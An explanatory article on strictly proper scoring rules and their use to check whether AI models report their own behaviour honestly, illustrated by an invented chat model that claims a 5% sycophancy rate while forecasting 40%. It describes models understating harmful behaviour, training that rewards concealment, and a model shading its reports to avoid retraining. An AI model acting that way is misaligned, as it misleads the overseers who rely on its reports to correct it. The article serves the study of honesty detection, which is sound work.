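# Strictly proper scoring rules for eliciting predictions and detecting dishonest self-reports

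## Forecasts, self-reports and the idea of checking one against the other

A scoring rule is a formula that computes a score from a stated probability and the actual outcome. Meteorologists use scoring rules to grade weather forecasts, statisticians use them to fit models to data, and AI developers use them to train systems that state how sure they are. A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster can expect its highest score only by stating the probability it believes, which gives it a reason to be honest.

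This suggests a test for AI systems. A system that describes its own behaviour in conversation may give a flattering answer, because it isn't penalised for flattery there. If the same system has to give a probability for its behaviour, and is scored on how well that probability fits what it then does, a flattering answer lowers its expected score. When the two answers differ, dishonesty in the first is one possible explanation.

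### Why one outcome settles so little

A probabilistic forecast gives the chance of an event, such as a 40% chance of rain tomorrow, rather than a yes or no. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2004) defines it more generally as a probability distribution over all possible outcomes. If there are only two outcomes, a single number is enough.

One day's weather can't refute a forecast of a 40% chance of rain, or any other forecast except 0% or 100%. Rain is consistent with both a 40% forecast and a 5% forecast. It is some evidence for the 40% forecast, since rain is eight times as likely if the chance was 40% as if it was 5%. But even when 5% is the correct forecast, it will rain on about one such day in twenty.

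A long run of forecasts can be visibly wrong. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, sorted 85 rain forecasts by the probability stated. It rained in 7% of the cases where the forecaster had put the chance below 20%, and in only half of those where he had put it at 80% or more. Rain was more frequent when he gave it a higher chance, but his numbers were mostly too high, so the forecasts were poorly calibrated. Forecasts are well calibrated when events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities.

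The table does not show that the forecaster was saying something he didn't believe, because the frequencies would look the same whether he sincerely overrated his ability to predict rain or thought "60%" and wrote "80%".

Forecasters can have reasons to report a probability they don't believe. Brier worried about what his colleagues called "hedging" or "playing the system", because it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect one's score than to predict the weather. Suppose a weather office counts how often its forecaster is right, and treats any probability above 50% as a forecast of rain. If he believes the chance of rain is 40%, he gets the same score by reporting 0%. Forecasters may also have outside stakes, which are gains or losses that depend on the report but not through the score. For example, if the public forgives false alarms but never missed storms, a forecaster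 has a motive to overstate the chance of every storm.

Forecasters also fail to report what they think when they leave out the probability. A forecaster who thinks rain is somewhat likely but announces "rain" conveys more confidence than he has. Brown, in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, quotes the meteorologist Allan Murphy, who in 1993 called the habit of ignoring uncertainty in forecasts "an extreme form of inconsistency".

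### Honesty and accuracy

A report is honest if it states what the person believes, and accurate if it is correct. Honesty and accuracy usually occur together, which makes them easy to confuse, but a person can sincerely report a mistaken belief or tell a lie that happens to be true.

If a chat model's training text ended before an election, it may name the previous prime minister when asked who holds the office now. That answer is wrong, but it is an honest error. A lie can also turn out to be true. Suppose a man believes that the last train leaves at nine, and tells a rival that it leaves at ten, hoping the rival will miss it. If the timetable changed that morning without his knowledge and the train now leaves at ten, his statement is true even though he meant to deceive.

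*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI company Anthropic, defines a model as lying when it generates statements that it believes to be false. This definition correctly excludes honest errors. Applied to the man at the station, it makes him a liar, because it depends on what he believes and not on the timetable.

Evaluators often check statements only against the facts, because facts are easier to establish than beliefs. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) argues that many tests presented as measures of honesty actually measure accuracy. On its own test, designed to measure the two separately, larger models were more accurate but no more honest, and leading models that did well on truthfulness tests had a substantial tendency to lie under pressure. The models tested date from early 2025 and later ones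 may behave differently, but that would not affect the criticism of the other tests.

Let p be the probability the forecaster believes, r the probability it reports, and q the actual probability of the event. A report is honest if r = p and accurate if r is close to q. A strictly proper rule directly encourages honesty. It also gives the forecaster a reason to improve p, because better beliefs earn better scores, but it can't supply knowledge the forecaster lacks.

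### Why a language model's conduct has a rate

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). To produce an answer, the software draws a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. The same question can therefore get different answers. An operator can turn the randomness off, but small changes in the wording of the question may still change the answer. It is therefore more useful to ask how often a model gives in when a user objects, and in which conversations, than to ask whether it does.

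Two kinds of training matter for what follows. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, adjusting the network's internal numbers (its weights) so that its text becomes more like the examples. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a program or a person gives each attempt a reward, and training adjusts the weights to make well-rewarded kinds of attempt more likely.

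Reinforcement learning is the most direct way for a score to matter to a language model, because nobody can pay it. A human forecaster hears the rule and works out what to write. A model goes through many scored forecasts in training and comes out with whatever habits scored well. (A tester can also just describe the scoring rule in the prompt and hope that the model acts on it. That is a weaker sort of incentive.)

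Training can also teach a model to misreport. According to *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, some dishonesty in language models, such as overstating confidence or concealing evidence of covert actions, may arise because reinforcement learning inadvertently rewards it. If graders prefer reassuring answers, a model will earn more reward for describing itself reassuringly than for describing itself correctly.

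### A model that says 5%

Suppose a chat model answers a factual question correctly, and the user objects without giving a reason. The model then either keeps its answer or abandons it.

In ordinary conversation, someone asks the model how often it abandons a correct answer under pushback of this kind. Its answer, 5%, is its self-report, which is not scored. A tester then asks for the probability that the model will give in on a test run, and scores the answer against what the model does. This answer, 40%, is its self-forecast. The tester carries out 100 runs and the model gives in on 40 of them, so the measured rate is 40%. This invented example also stipulates that the model believes the probability is 40%, although no tester could observe that belief.

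A hundred runs are enough to rule out the 5%. The measured rate of 40% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the actual probability is probably between 30% and 50%. A model that gave in 5% of the time would essentially never do so on forty runs out of a hundred.

Language models sometimes drop a correct answer under pushback, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured it as one of nine behaviours across twelve model configurations from six developers. They recorded how often each model dropped correct answers to exam questions in various subjects, and asked the model to predict its rate for each subject. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B predicted 0% in every subject. Over all nine evaluations, direct self-reports understated harmful behaviour, with an average error of −0.19. Part of the understatement came from asking models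 about themselves. For behaviours where a high rate is harmful, their estimates were 0.15 lower for themselves than for capable AI agents in general.

This looks a lot like flattery, but Blandfort and Pawar compared what models said with what they did, not with what they believed. They graded the predictions mainly by correlation, which measures whether a model could distinguish the subjects where it gives in more from those where it gives in less. Correlation isn't a strictly proper score, because a model that reported half of every rate it believed would score the same.

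That is why the tester also needs a self-forecast. Suppose the tester knew only that the chat model reported 5% and gave in on 40 of 100 runs. The model might have believed 40% and reported 5%, or it might have sincerely believed 5% and been wrong about itself, just as the model with the out-of-date prime minister was wrong about the world. If the scoring works as intended, the self-forecast distinguishes these cases. It also catches a model that, like the man at the station, says something true that it believes is false, which a check against the facts would miss.

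| Self-report | Self-forecast | Measured rate | Simplest reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 40% | 40% | The model knows its rate and understates it |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | The model is honestly mistaken about itself |
| 5% | 40% | 5% | The model says something true that it does not believe |

### The four steps, and what each one needs

Put as a procedure, the idea runs like this:

1. Score the self-forecast with a strictly proper rule, so that honesty pays. One such rule is the quadratic score, −(r − y)², where y is 1 if the model gives in and 0 if it doesn't. Over the 100 invented runs a forecast of 40% averages −0.24 and a forecast of 5% averages −0.36, so the flattering number does worse. This step needs a forecaster that responds to the score and has no outside stake pulling harder. It also needs an outcome that neither the forecast nor the forecaster can change, which is a lot to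 ask when the forecaster is also the one acting.
2. Read the scored forecast as the model's belief. There has to be a belief to read, meaning some reasonably stable expectation about its own conduct that the model draws on when accuracy counts, and the model has to be competent at turning that expectation into a number.
3. Compare that belief with the unscored self-report. Both answers must be about the same thing. A model asked how often it "changes its mind when challenged" might count conversations in which the user had a good argument, while the test contains only baseless objections. And if the self-report was "rarely", somebody has to decide what number that stands for.
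4. Treat a gap as a possible sign of dishonesty. The gap has to be larger than the ordinary variation between repeated answers, and the tester has to rule out duller explanations, such as a model that takes less care when nothing depends on the answer.

Strictly proper scoring rules assume that the forecaster has a belief to report, and one objection is that language models have none. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) raises this worry by asking whether it is even meaningful to call an AI honest about its own thoughts. It proposes that a self-description counts as introspection only if it is accurate and causally tied to what it describes, so a model that has merely picked up a correct description of itself doesn't qualify.

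The four steps don't require the chat model to have any inner view of itself. A model without one might expect to give in 40% of the time only because its training text included many articles about chatbots that do. If it then tells users the figure is 5%, it is still misreporting what it expects. Where the expectation came from matters a great deal for whether the model knows itself, but much less for whether it is being honest with the user.

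### From weather forecasts to language models

Of these ideas, scoring has the longest history. Brier, a statistician at the US Weather Bureau, published the quadratic score in 1950 as a scheme that would not tempt forecasters to misstate their beliefs. Some colleagues had already tried it for several months on rain forecasts for six-hour periods, and he attributed some of the early criticism to their disillusionment at how little they could predict with confidence. In September 1951 the statistician I. J. Good lectured to the Royal Statistical Society on a way of encouraging people to make accurate probability estimates. The lecture became a 1952 paper, later reprinted as Good (1992), *Rational Decisions*, which introduced the logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability assigned to what happened. In 1956 John McCarthy, better known as a founder of AI research, wrote about how to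 pay a weatherman. As McCarthy (1981) recalled in a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, the first problem was to get the weatherman to tell his actual subjective probabilities, and the next was to get him to carry out the experiments that the client would have wanted. He added that the mathematician Gleason had found an error in the case with only two possible weathers. Hendrickson and Buehler (1971), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters*, generalised McCarthy's description of which rules are proper. Leonard Savage published his own characterisation the same year, and Gneiting and Raftery later gave it a rigorous form. They also showed that statisticians can fit a model to data by choosing the version with the best average score, and that maximum likelihood, the standard method of fitting, is a special case. The basic training of language models is maximum likelihood applied to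 text, which adjusts the weights to raise the logarithm of the probability given to each token that actually came next. Developers have since begun to put scoring rules into the reward in reinforcement learning too, so that a model learns to attach a probability to its own answers.

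## What makes a scoring rule strictly proper

The chat model in the invented example believes that it has a 40% chance of giving in on a test run. Before the run it has to state a probability r, without knowing whether y will be 1 (it gives in) or 0 (it doesn't). Under a scoring rule S, its report will earn S(r,1) in the first case and S(r,0) in the second, so a forecaster with belief p expects a score of

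p × S(r,1) + (1 − p) × S(r,0).

A rule is proper if no report ever has a higher expected score than r = p, whatever p is. It is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score, which rules out ties. A rule that awards one point regardless of the forecast is proper but not strictly proper, because all reports score the same and the rule gives nobody a reason to be honest.

All the scores here are rewards, so −0.24 is better than −0.36. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) notes that most recent work treats scores as penalties, where lower is better, so readers who look up these rules elsewhere should check the sign.

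### What a lie costs under the quadratic score

The quadratic score is −(1 − r)² if the event happens and −r² if it doesn't. A forecaster with belief p therefore expects −p(1 − r)² − (1 − p)r², which multiplies out to −(p − 2pr + r²). Rearranging gives

expected score = −(r − p)² − p(1 − p).

The second term is the expected loss from not knowing the outcome, and the forecaster can't change it because it doesn't contain r. The first term is zero when r = p and negative otherwise, so the quadratic score is strictly proper. A forecaster who believes p but reports r lowers their expected score by exactly (r − p)².

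If the chat model honestly reports 40%, its expected score is −0.40 × 0.60 = −0.24. If it instead reports 5%, its expected score falls by 0.35² = 0.1225 to −0.3625.

The honest forecast of 40% scores better only on average. The model will probably hold out on any one run, and then the flattering 5% forecast scores −0.0025 while the honest one scores −0.16. This happens on six runs out of ten. The 5% forecast still does worse overall because it scores −0.9025 on the other four, against −0.36 for the honest forecast.

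For the logarithmic score, the expected score is p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r), and its slope in r is p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r). The slope is positive when r is below p and negative when r is above it, so the expected score peaks only at r = p. With natural logarithms, the chat model's expected score is about −0.673 if it reports 40% and about −1.229 if it reports 5%.

### Plausible rules that don't work

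A simpler rule, the linear score, gives a forecaster the probability it assigned to what actually happened, which is r if the event happens and 1 − r if it doesn't. This rule is improper, even though forecasts closer to the outcome score higher. The expected score is pr + (1 − p)(1 − r), which for a belief of 40% simplifies to 0.6 − 0.2r, so the best report is 0 rather than 40%. The chat model's expected score is 0.52 if it says 40%, 0.59 if it says 5%, and 0.60 if it says it never gives in.

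Grading forecasts by their average absolute error is equivalent to using the linear score, which is 1 − |r − y|. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005) note in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification* that absolute error is not proper. Squaring the error makes the rule strictly proper.

The zero-one score gives one point if the outcome with the higher forecast probability happens. The weather office used this score when it counted any probability above 50% as a forecast of rain. Under this rule, the chat model's expected score is 0.60 whether it reports 40%, 5% or 0%. The rule is proper but not strictly proper, so it neither rewards nor discourages the lie.

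Adjusting a strictly proper rule can also break it. The rule stays strictly proper if you multiply every score by the same positive number or add an amount that depends only on the outcome, but not if you multiply by an amount that depends on the outcome. Suppose a tester cares most about the runs where the model gives in, and counts the quadratic score double on those runs. A model that believes it has a 40% chance of giving in then maximizes its expected score by reporting 0.8/(0.8 + 0.6), or about 57%.

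Skill scores, which meteorologists use to compare forecasts made in different conditions, can have a similar problem. A skill score measures a forecaster's improvement on a reference forecast, such as the historical average, as a share of the greatest possible improvement. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. For skill scores based on the quadratic score, however, Murphy showed in 1973 that the gain from misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

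### The convex curve behind every strictly proper rule

A general test for which rules work is easiest to see on a graph with the belief p on the horizontal axis. Each report r has its own straight line showing its expected score, which runs from S(r,0) at p = 0 to S(r,1) at p = 1. Under the quadratic score, the line for a report of 5% runs from −0.0025 to −0.9025.

Choosing a report therefore means choosing a line. *Dual Scoring*, by Chambers, Healy and Lambert, similarly describes a scoring rule as a menu of payoffs that depend on the outcome. A forecaster who wants the highest expected score picks the line that is highest at its own belief.

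Let G(p) be the height of the highest line at p. G is convex because it is the maximum of straight lines, meaning that a straight segment joining two points on its curve never passes below the curve. If the rule is strictly proper, the line for the report p is higher at p than every other line, so G(p) is the expected score of an honest report. The line for a report r then touches the curve at r and lies below it everywhere else, so it is a tangent.

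The construction also works in reverse. Draw any strictly convex curve (one with no straight stretches), take its tangent at r, and read off the height of the tangent at each end:

S(r,1) = G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r)

S(r,0) = G(r) − rG′(r)

Here G′(r) is the slope of the curve at r. If the curve has a corner at r, G′(r) can be the slope of any line that touches the curve there without crossing it. Gneiting and Raftery proved that this recipe produces all strictly proper rules and only those. They assume that scores are finite, except that a forecaster may score minus infinity for giving a 0% chance to something that then happens.

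For the quadratic score, G(p) = −p(1 − p) is a bowl-shaped curve that is 0 at p = 0 and p = 1 and −0.25 at p = 0.5. At the report r = 0.05, its height is −0.0475 and its slope is −0.9. At the chat model's belief of 0.40, the tangent from that point has height −0.0475 − 0.9 × 0.35 = −0.3625, while the curve has height −0.24. The difference, 0.1225, is the expected score the model loses by reporting 0.05 instead of its true belief.

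The same is true of every strictly proper rule: the expected loss from reporting r while believing p is the gap at p between the curve and the tangent drawn at r,

G(p) − G(r) − (p − r)G′(r).

Mathematicians call this gap a Bregman divergence. For the logarithmic score it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure in information theory of how far one probability distribution is from another.

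The recipe can produce rules that few people would guess. For example, G(p) = p³ gives a score of 3r² − 2r³ if the event happens and −2r³ if it doesn't. This rule encourages honesty, although that isn't obvious from the formulas. The chat model's expected score is 0.064 if it honestly reports 40% and less than 0.003 if it reports 5%.

The picture also shows why the zero-one and linear scores are not strictly proper. For the zero-one score, G is a V with its tip at 50%. All reports below 50% share one line, so they earn the same expected score. The linear score has the same V as its upper edge, but its line for a report of 40% touches the V only at the tip, at p = 0.50, when it should touch at p = 0.40. At p = 0.40, the line's height is 0.52 and the V's is 0.60.

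### Three strictly proper scores compared

The spherical score is the linear score (the probability assigned to what happened) divided by √(r² + (1 − r)²), where r is the reported probability of the event. This division makes it strictly proper. A forecaster who believes the probability is p and reports it honestly has an expected score of G(p) = √(p² + (1 − p)²).

The table compares the three common rules. The first four rows after the range assume a belief of 40%.

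| | Quadratic | Logarithmic | Spherical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Range of scores | −1 to 0 | −∞ to 0 | 0 to 1 |
| Expected score for reporting 40% | −0.2400 | −0.6730 | 0.7211 |
| Expected score for reporting 5% | −0.3625 | −1.2291 | 0.6202 |
| Cost of reporting 5% | 0.1225 | 0.5561 | 0.1009 |
| Cost of reporting 35% | 0.0025 | 0.0054 | 0.0032 |
| Score if an event forecast at 5% happens | −0.9025 | −2.996 | 0.053 |
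| Score if an event forecast at 0.1% happens | −0.998 | −6.908 | 0.001 |

The columns are on different scales, so comparing values within a column is more useful than comparing 0.5561 with 0.1225 across columns. Reporting 5% lowers the expected score 49 times as much as reporting 35% does under the quadratic score, about 103 times as much under the logarithmic score and about 32 times as much under the spherical score.

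The quadratic, spherical and logarithmic scores differ most in how they treat confident errors. If an event happens, a forecast of 0.1% scores only slightly worse than a forecast of 5% under the quadratic and spherical scores, but much worse under the logarithmic score. A forecast of 0% gets a logarithmic score of minus infinity if the event happens, and the forecaster's average stays there no matter how many good forecasts it makes. Llama-3.3-70B, which predicted that it would never drop a correct answer in any subject, would have got that score the first time it dropped one.

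Whether an unlimited penalty is a fault depends on what the score is for. Someone who calls an event impossible has in effect offered to bet any amount against it, so an unlimited penalty matches the bet. But a forecaster who reports 0% may only have rounded down from 0.4%. Unbounded scores also cause practical problems in training.

Under the quadratic score, the expected penalty for reporting 5% when you believe 40% is the same as for reporting 40% when you believe 5%. Gneiting and Raftery credit Savage with showing that, for two outcomes, any rule with this symmetry must have an expected penalty for misreporting proportional to (r − p)², so it is the quadratic score apart from scaling and shifting. The logarithmic score lacks this symmetry, with an expected penalty of 0.56 for reporting 5% when you believe 40% and 0.33 for the reverse.

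With more than two possible outcomes, another difference appears. The logarithmic score still depends only on the probability given to what happened. The quadratic and spherical scores also depend on how the forecaster divided the remaining probability among the outcomes that didn't happen. (The general version of the quadratic score adds up squared errors over all outcomes, so with two outcomes it gives twice the numbers used here.)

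### Small lies are cheap

If the chat model assigns an event a 40% probability but reports 35%, its expected quadratic score falls by only 0.0025. Every smooth, strictly proper rule penalizes small misreports only slightly, because the expected score peaks at the honest report and is therefore flat there. The expected loss from a small misreport d is roughly ½G″(p)d², where G″ measures how sharply the curve G bends, so halving the misreport divides the loss by about four.

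Waghmare and Ziegel explain that this curvature determines how each rule behaves near the truth. The quadratic score has the same curvature everywhere, so a misreport of five percentage points always lowers the expected score by 0.0025. The logarithmic score curves much more sharply near 0% and 100%. Under that rule, reporting 35% instead of 40% lowers the expected score by 0.0054, but reporting 1% instead of 6% lowers it by 0.059, about eleven times as much.

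Chance can easily hide a difference of 0.0025. The honest forecast scores 0.0625 better than the 35% forecast on each run where the model gives in and 0.0375 worse on each run where it doesn't. Over 100 runs, the 35% forecast therefore gets the better total if the model gives in 37 times or fewer, which happens about three times in ten if the actual probability is 40%. The honest forecast's expected lead reaches twice its standard error only after roughly 1,500 runs.

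Multiplying all the scores by a thousand doesn't make the penalty for a small lie easier to distinguish from random variation, because both grow by the same factor. It does increase the penalty relative to any outside stake the forecaster has. Without such a stake, the forecaster still has no reason to shade its forecast, but it has only a weak incentive to get the last few percentage points right. A scored forecast of 40% is therefore much better evidence against a belief of 5% than against a belief of 35%.

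### A score as a collection of bets

We can also read a proper score as the total result of many yes-or-no decisions. Suppose a ticket pays 1 if the chat model gives in and nothing if it doesn't. A buyer who wants to make money on average should buy the ticket exactly when its price is below the probability that the model gives in.

Now suppose there is a ticket at every price from 0 to 1, and a broker buys every ticket cheaper than the model's reported forecast, r. The tickets pay out ry in total and cost r²/2, so the profit is ry − r²/2. Twice this profit is 2ry − r², which is the quadratic score plus y. The extra y doesn't affect the model's choice of report, as long as the report can't change whether the model gives in.

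If the model reports 5%, the broker passes up every ticket priced between 0.05 and 0.40, all of which are bargains by the model's own estimate. Each would have made an average profit of 0.175, so the forgone profit is 0.35 × 0.175 = 0.06125, and doubling this gives 0.1225 again. If the model reports 35%, the broker misses only the tickets priced between 0.35 and 0.40, which are few and only slightly underpriced, so the smaller lie loses little profit.

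Other proper scores correspond to different numbers of tickets at each price. Equivalently, Buja and colleagues describe every proper rule as a mixture of yes-or-no classification errors at different thresholds. The weight on a threshold c is the curvature G″(c). For the quadratic score, the weight is 2 everywhere. For the logarithmic score, it is 1/(c(1 − c)), which is 4 at a threshold of 50% and about 101 at a threshold of 1%, so extreme probabilities matter far more. The zero-one score puts all its weight on 50%.

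Schervish proved, and Gneiting and Raftery restate, that a rule of this kind is strictly proper exactly when every interval of thresholds, however narrow, has some weight. If there were no tickets priced between 10% and 50%, the chat model could report 11% instead of 40% without losing anything.

It also helps with choosing a rule. A developer who decided to hold back any model that gives in more than 10% of the time would care most about whether a forecast is on the correct side of 10%, and could use a rule with most of its weight near 10%. Buja and colleagues call this tailoring and expect it to help most when the forecasts come from a simple model that can't be accurate at every probability at once.

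An honest forecaster with a correct belief has the best expected score under all of these rules. But Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. Suppose the actual probability is 10%, and one forecaster says 1% while another says 22%. Under the quadratic score the 1% forecast is better, falling short of the best expected score by 0.0081 rather than 0.0144. Under the logarithmic score the 22% forecast is better, falling short by 0.050 rather than 0.144. Both rankings are valid because the two scores give different weight to the decisions someone might base on the forecast.

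*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the threshold reading to design a reward for language models. The model answers a question and states its confidence that the answer is correct. For a threshold t, the system gives the answer if the stated confidence is at least t and otherwise says it doesn't know. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one −1, and abstaining earns 2t − 1, so answering has the higher expected reward exactly when the chance of being correct is above t. Averaging the reward evenly over all thresholds gives 2ry − r², the broker's doubled profit, where r is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Putting more weight on thresholds near 0 and 1 gives a version of the logarithmic score, which the paper keeps finite by cutting off the extremes.

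### An honest forecaster can know very little

A forecaster's average score over many forecasts can be low for two different reasons. The stated probabilities may not match how often the events happen, or they may match but barely distinguish the events that will happen from those that won't.

In an extended version of the invented example, 50 of the 100 runs use history questions and 50 use arithmetic questions. The model gives in on 30 of the history runs (60%) and 10 of the arithmetic runs (20%), for a total of 40. Three forecasters could score as follows under the quadratic score.

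| Forecast for history | Forecast for arithmetic | Calibration error | Resolution | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 40% | 0 | 0 | −0.24 |
| 60% | 20% | 0 | 0.04 | −0.20 |
| 40% | 0% | 0.04 | 0.04 | −0.24 |

To get the middle columns, group the runs by the probability stated. Calibration error is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the measured rate in each group. Resolution is the average squared difference between each group's measured rate and the overall rate, so it is high if the forecaster separates the runs where the model tends to give in from those where it doesn't. The average score is then

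−(overall rate) × (1 − overall rate) + resolution − calibration error.

The first term, −0.24 here, depends only on the outcomes. *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (2022) describes the corresponding term, called uncertainty, as the expected score of a forecaster that always states the long-run average. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows that every strictly proper score, not just the quadratic score, has this three-way split, although the formulas for the terms differ.

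The forecaster that says 40% every time may be honest, and its forecasts are perfectly calibrated because the model gives in on 40% of the runs. But the forecaster hasn't noticed that the model gives in three times as often on history questions as on arithmetic questions, and a strictly proper rule can't supply that information.

The forecaster that says 40% and 0% has noticed the difference, but its numbers are 20 points too low in both subjects. Under the quadratic score what it gains from resolution it loses again through poor calibration, so it ends up level with the forecaster that knew only the overall rate. (Under the logarithmic score it would do infinitely worse, because it said 0% and the model gave in ten times.)

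A tester can separate the two by recalibrating, which means replacing each stated probability with how often the event happened when the forecaster stated it. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) divides the expected loss into a calibration gap, which ideal recalibration removes, and a remainder, which recalibration can't change. Replacing "40%" with 60% and "0%" with 20% raises the low-balling forecaster's score from −0.24 to −0.20. The forecaster that always said 40% was already calibrated, so its score stays at −0.24. The low-balling forecaster's improvement shows that it had useful information. As with Brier's rain forecasts, the improvement doesn't show whether the forecaster believed its numbers.

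## What the honesty guarantee assumes about the forecaster and the outcome

A strictly proper rule gives the chat model a reason to forecast 40% if it believes 40%. A tester who wants to go the other way, from the forecast to the belief, needs a longer argument:

1. The model has a definite belief p about the outcome.
2. It chooses the report with the highest expected score.
3. It has no outside stake in what it reports.
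4. The tester observes the outcome and scores it correctly.
5. Neither the forecast nor the model changes the probability of the outcome.
6. So the model reports p.

The honesty guarantee depends on its premises. If one is false, the model may report something other than p even under a strictly proper rule. The no-influence assumption is mainly a problem for forecasters that predict themselves, but the other premises can fail for any forecaster, including someone who forecasts rain.

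### Beliefs that aren't a single number

Suppose the chat model expects to give in between 30% and 50% of the time but can't be more precise. The theorem doesn't determine what it will report, because there is no single p for the report to equal. A cautious forecaster might choose the report with the best guaranteed expected score, which under the quadratic rule is 50%. That report scores −0.25 whatever happens, while a report of 40% has an expected score of −0.26 if the actual probability is 50%. The tester would then mistake 50% for the model's belief, though it is only the upper end of the model's range.

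Human forecasters may often be in this position. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, question whether it is reasonable to assume that people hold exact probabilistic beliefs. They suggest asking coarser questions with starker rewards, such as whether the chance of an event is above some cutoff. A tester could ask the chat model whether it gives in more than 20% of the time. If the model's estimate is "30% to 50%", its answer is clearly yes, which is enough to distinguish it from a model whose estimate is 5%.

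### When admitting a fault has a price

Suppose that admitting a rate of r costs the chat model k × r, on top of whatever the score gives it. The cost might come from graders who prefer reassuring answers, or the model might expect its developer to retrain models that admit to faults. Its expected total under the quadratic score is

−(r − p)² − p(1 − p) − kr.

The slope in r is −2(r − p) − k, which is zero at

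r = p − k/2.

With a belief of 0.40 and k = 0.2, the model's best report is 0.30. Compared with an honest report, this lowers its expected score by 0.01 and its penalty by 0.02.

Any stake of this kind, however small, shifts the report, because the first percentage point of shading barely worsens the model's expected score but reduces the outside penalty as much as any other point. But a large lie requires a large stake. To lower the forecast from 40% to 5%, k would have to be 0.7.

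If the tester multiplies the score by a constant c, the best report becomes p − k/(2c). Doubling the score halves the shading, so the model reports 35%, and multiplying by ten brings it to 39%. In ordinary conversation c is zero. The stake alone then decides the answer, and the best report is 0%. (A model in that position might still say 5% if it expected nobody to believe 0%.)

This gives the tester a way to estimate the stake. If the model forecasts 30% at the original scale and 35% when the score counts double, the doubling has removed half of the shading, and removing the other half would give 40%. The estimate assumes that the stake is proportional to r and stays the same when the score changes.

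For other smooth rules, the best report satisfies (p − r)G″(r) = k, where G″ is again the curvature of the rule's convex curve. More curvature means less shading. With k = 0.2, a model that believes 40% reports about 35% under the logarithmic score. The difference between rules matters most near zero, where a model that believes 6% reports 5% under the logarithmic score but 0% under the quadratic score.

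A forecaster can also have a stake in the event itself, whatever it reports. If the chat model loses something every time it gives in, the loss is the same for every r, so it doesn't affect a forecaster that simply maximizes its expected total. It can affect a forecaster that values a payment differently depending on the outcome. *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 2012) shows that an expert's other stakes in the events can influence the probabilities that a scoring rule elicits. For example, a farmer might believe that the chance of rain is 40% and expect to be short of money if it stays dry, when an extra dollar would be worth twice as much to him. He would then care twice as much about his score on dry days, so under the quadratic rule he would report 0.4/(0.4 + 1.2), or 25%, without trying to mislead anyone.

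### Risk, and paying in lottery tickets

People don't always maximize expected payment, even when they have no outside stake. Many prefer a certain 50 dollars to an even chance of 100. A forecaster like that will give up some expected score to make the score more predictable, and under the quadratic rule a report of 50% earns the same score whichever outcome occurs. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* recounts a 1970 result by Winkler and Murphy. They showed that, for some attitudes to risk, a risk-averse forecaster reports close to equal probabilities, while a risk-seeking one reports a very sharp distribution.

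Suppose the payment is 1 − (r − y)² dollars. A forecaster who values money by its square root, a common model of risk aversion, reports about 42% when they believe 40%, and about 26% when they believe 20%. A forecaster who values money by its square likes risk, and reports exactly 20% when they believe 40%. Risk aversion therefore can't explain why a model that believes 40% would forecast 5%, because it would raise the forecast above 40%. A taste for risk could explain part of the difference.

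Hossain and Okui published a remedy in 2013, the binarized scoring rule, which rewards forecasters with a chance of winning a fixed prize. A forecaster who reports r wins with probability 1 − (1 − r)² if the event happens and 1 − r² if it doesn't. Because the forecaster either wins the prize or gets nothing, attitudes to larger and smaller sums no longer matter. Anyone who wants the best chance of winning gets it by reporting their belief. The organizer can run the lottery by drawing two random numbers between 0 and 1. The forecaster wins if the event happens and the report is above the smaller number, or if the event doesn't happen and the report is below the larger one.

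Someone who believes an event is 80% likely and reports 80% has a 96% chance of winning if the event happens and a 36% chance if it doesn't, for an overall chance of 84%. If they report 70% instead, the chances are 91% and 51%, and the overall chance falls to 83%.

### What people did when they saw the incentives

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson tested the binarized rule on students at the University of Pittsburgh. Elicitation methods are usually hard to test because nobody knows the true beliefs, so they supplied the belief. In each of ten rounds, a computer picked a red or a blue urn, and participants learned the chance that it was red (20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%). They then had to state that chance, which only required repeating the number. A good report could win them 8 dollars.

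All the groups learned that reporting their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning. The groups differed in what else they learned about the payment.

| What participants knew beyond that | False reports, all rounds | False reports when the chance wasn't 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The exact chances of winning for any report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, plus a calculator that combined them | 32.5% | 39.8% |
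| How the lottery worked, without numbers | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Nothing | 21.7% | 20.3% |

The participants who saw the exact chances but had no calculator misreported most. Only 15% of them gave the correct number in all ten rounds, compared with half of those who never saw the chances. The first group's false reports were off by 17 percentage points on average and tended towards 50%. Another group saw the chance of winning they had earned only after each round, and their share of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

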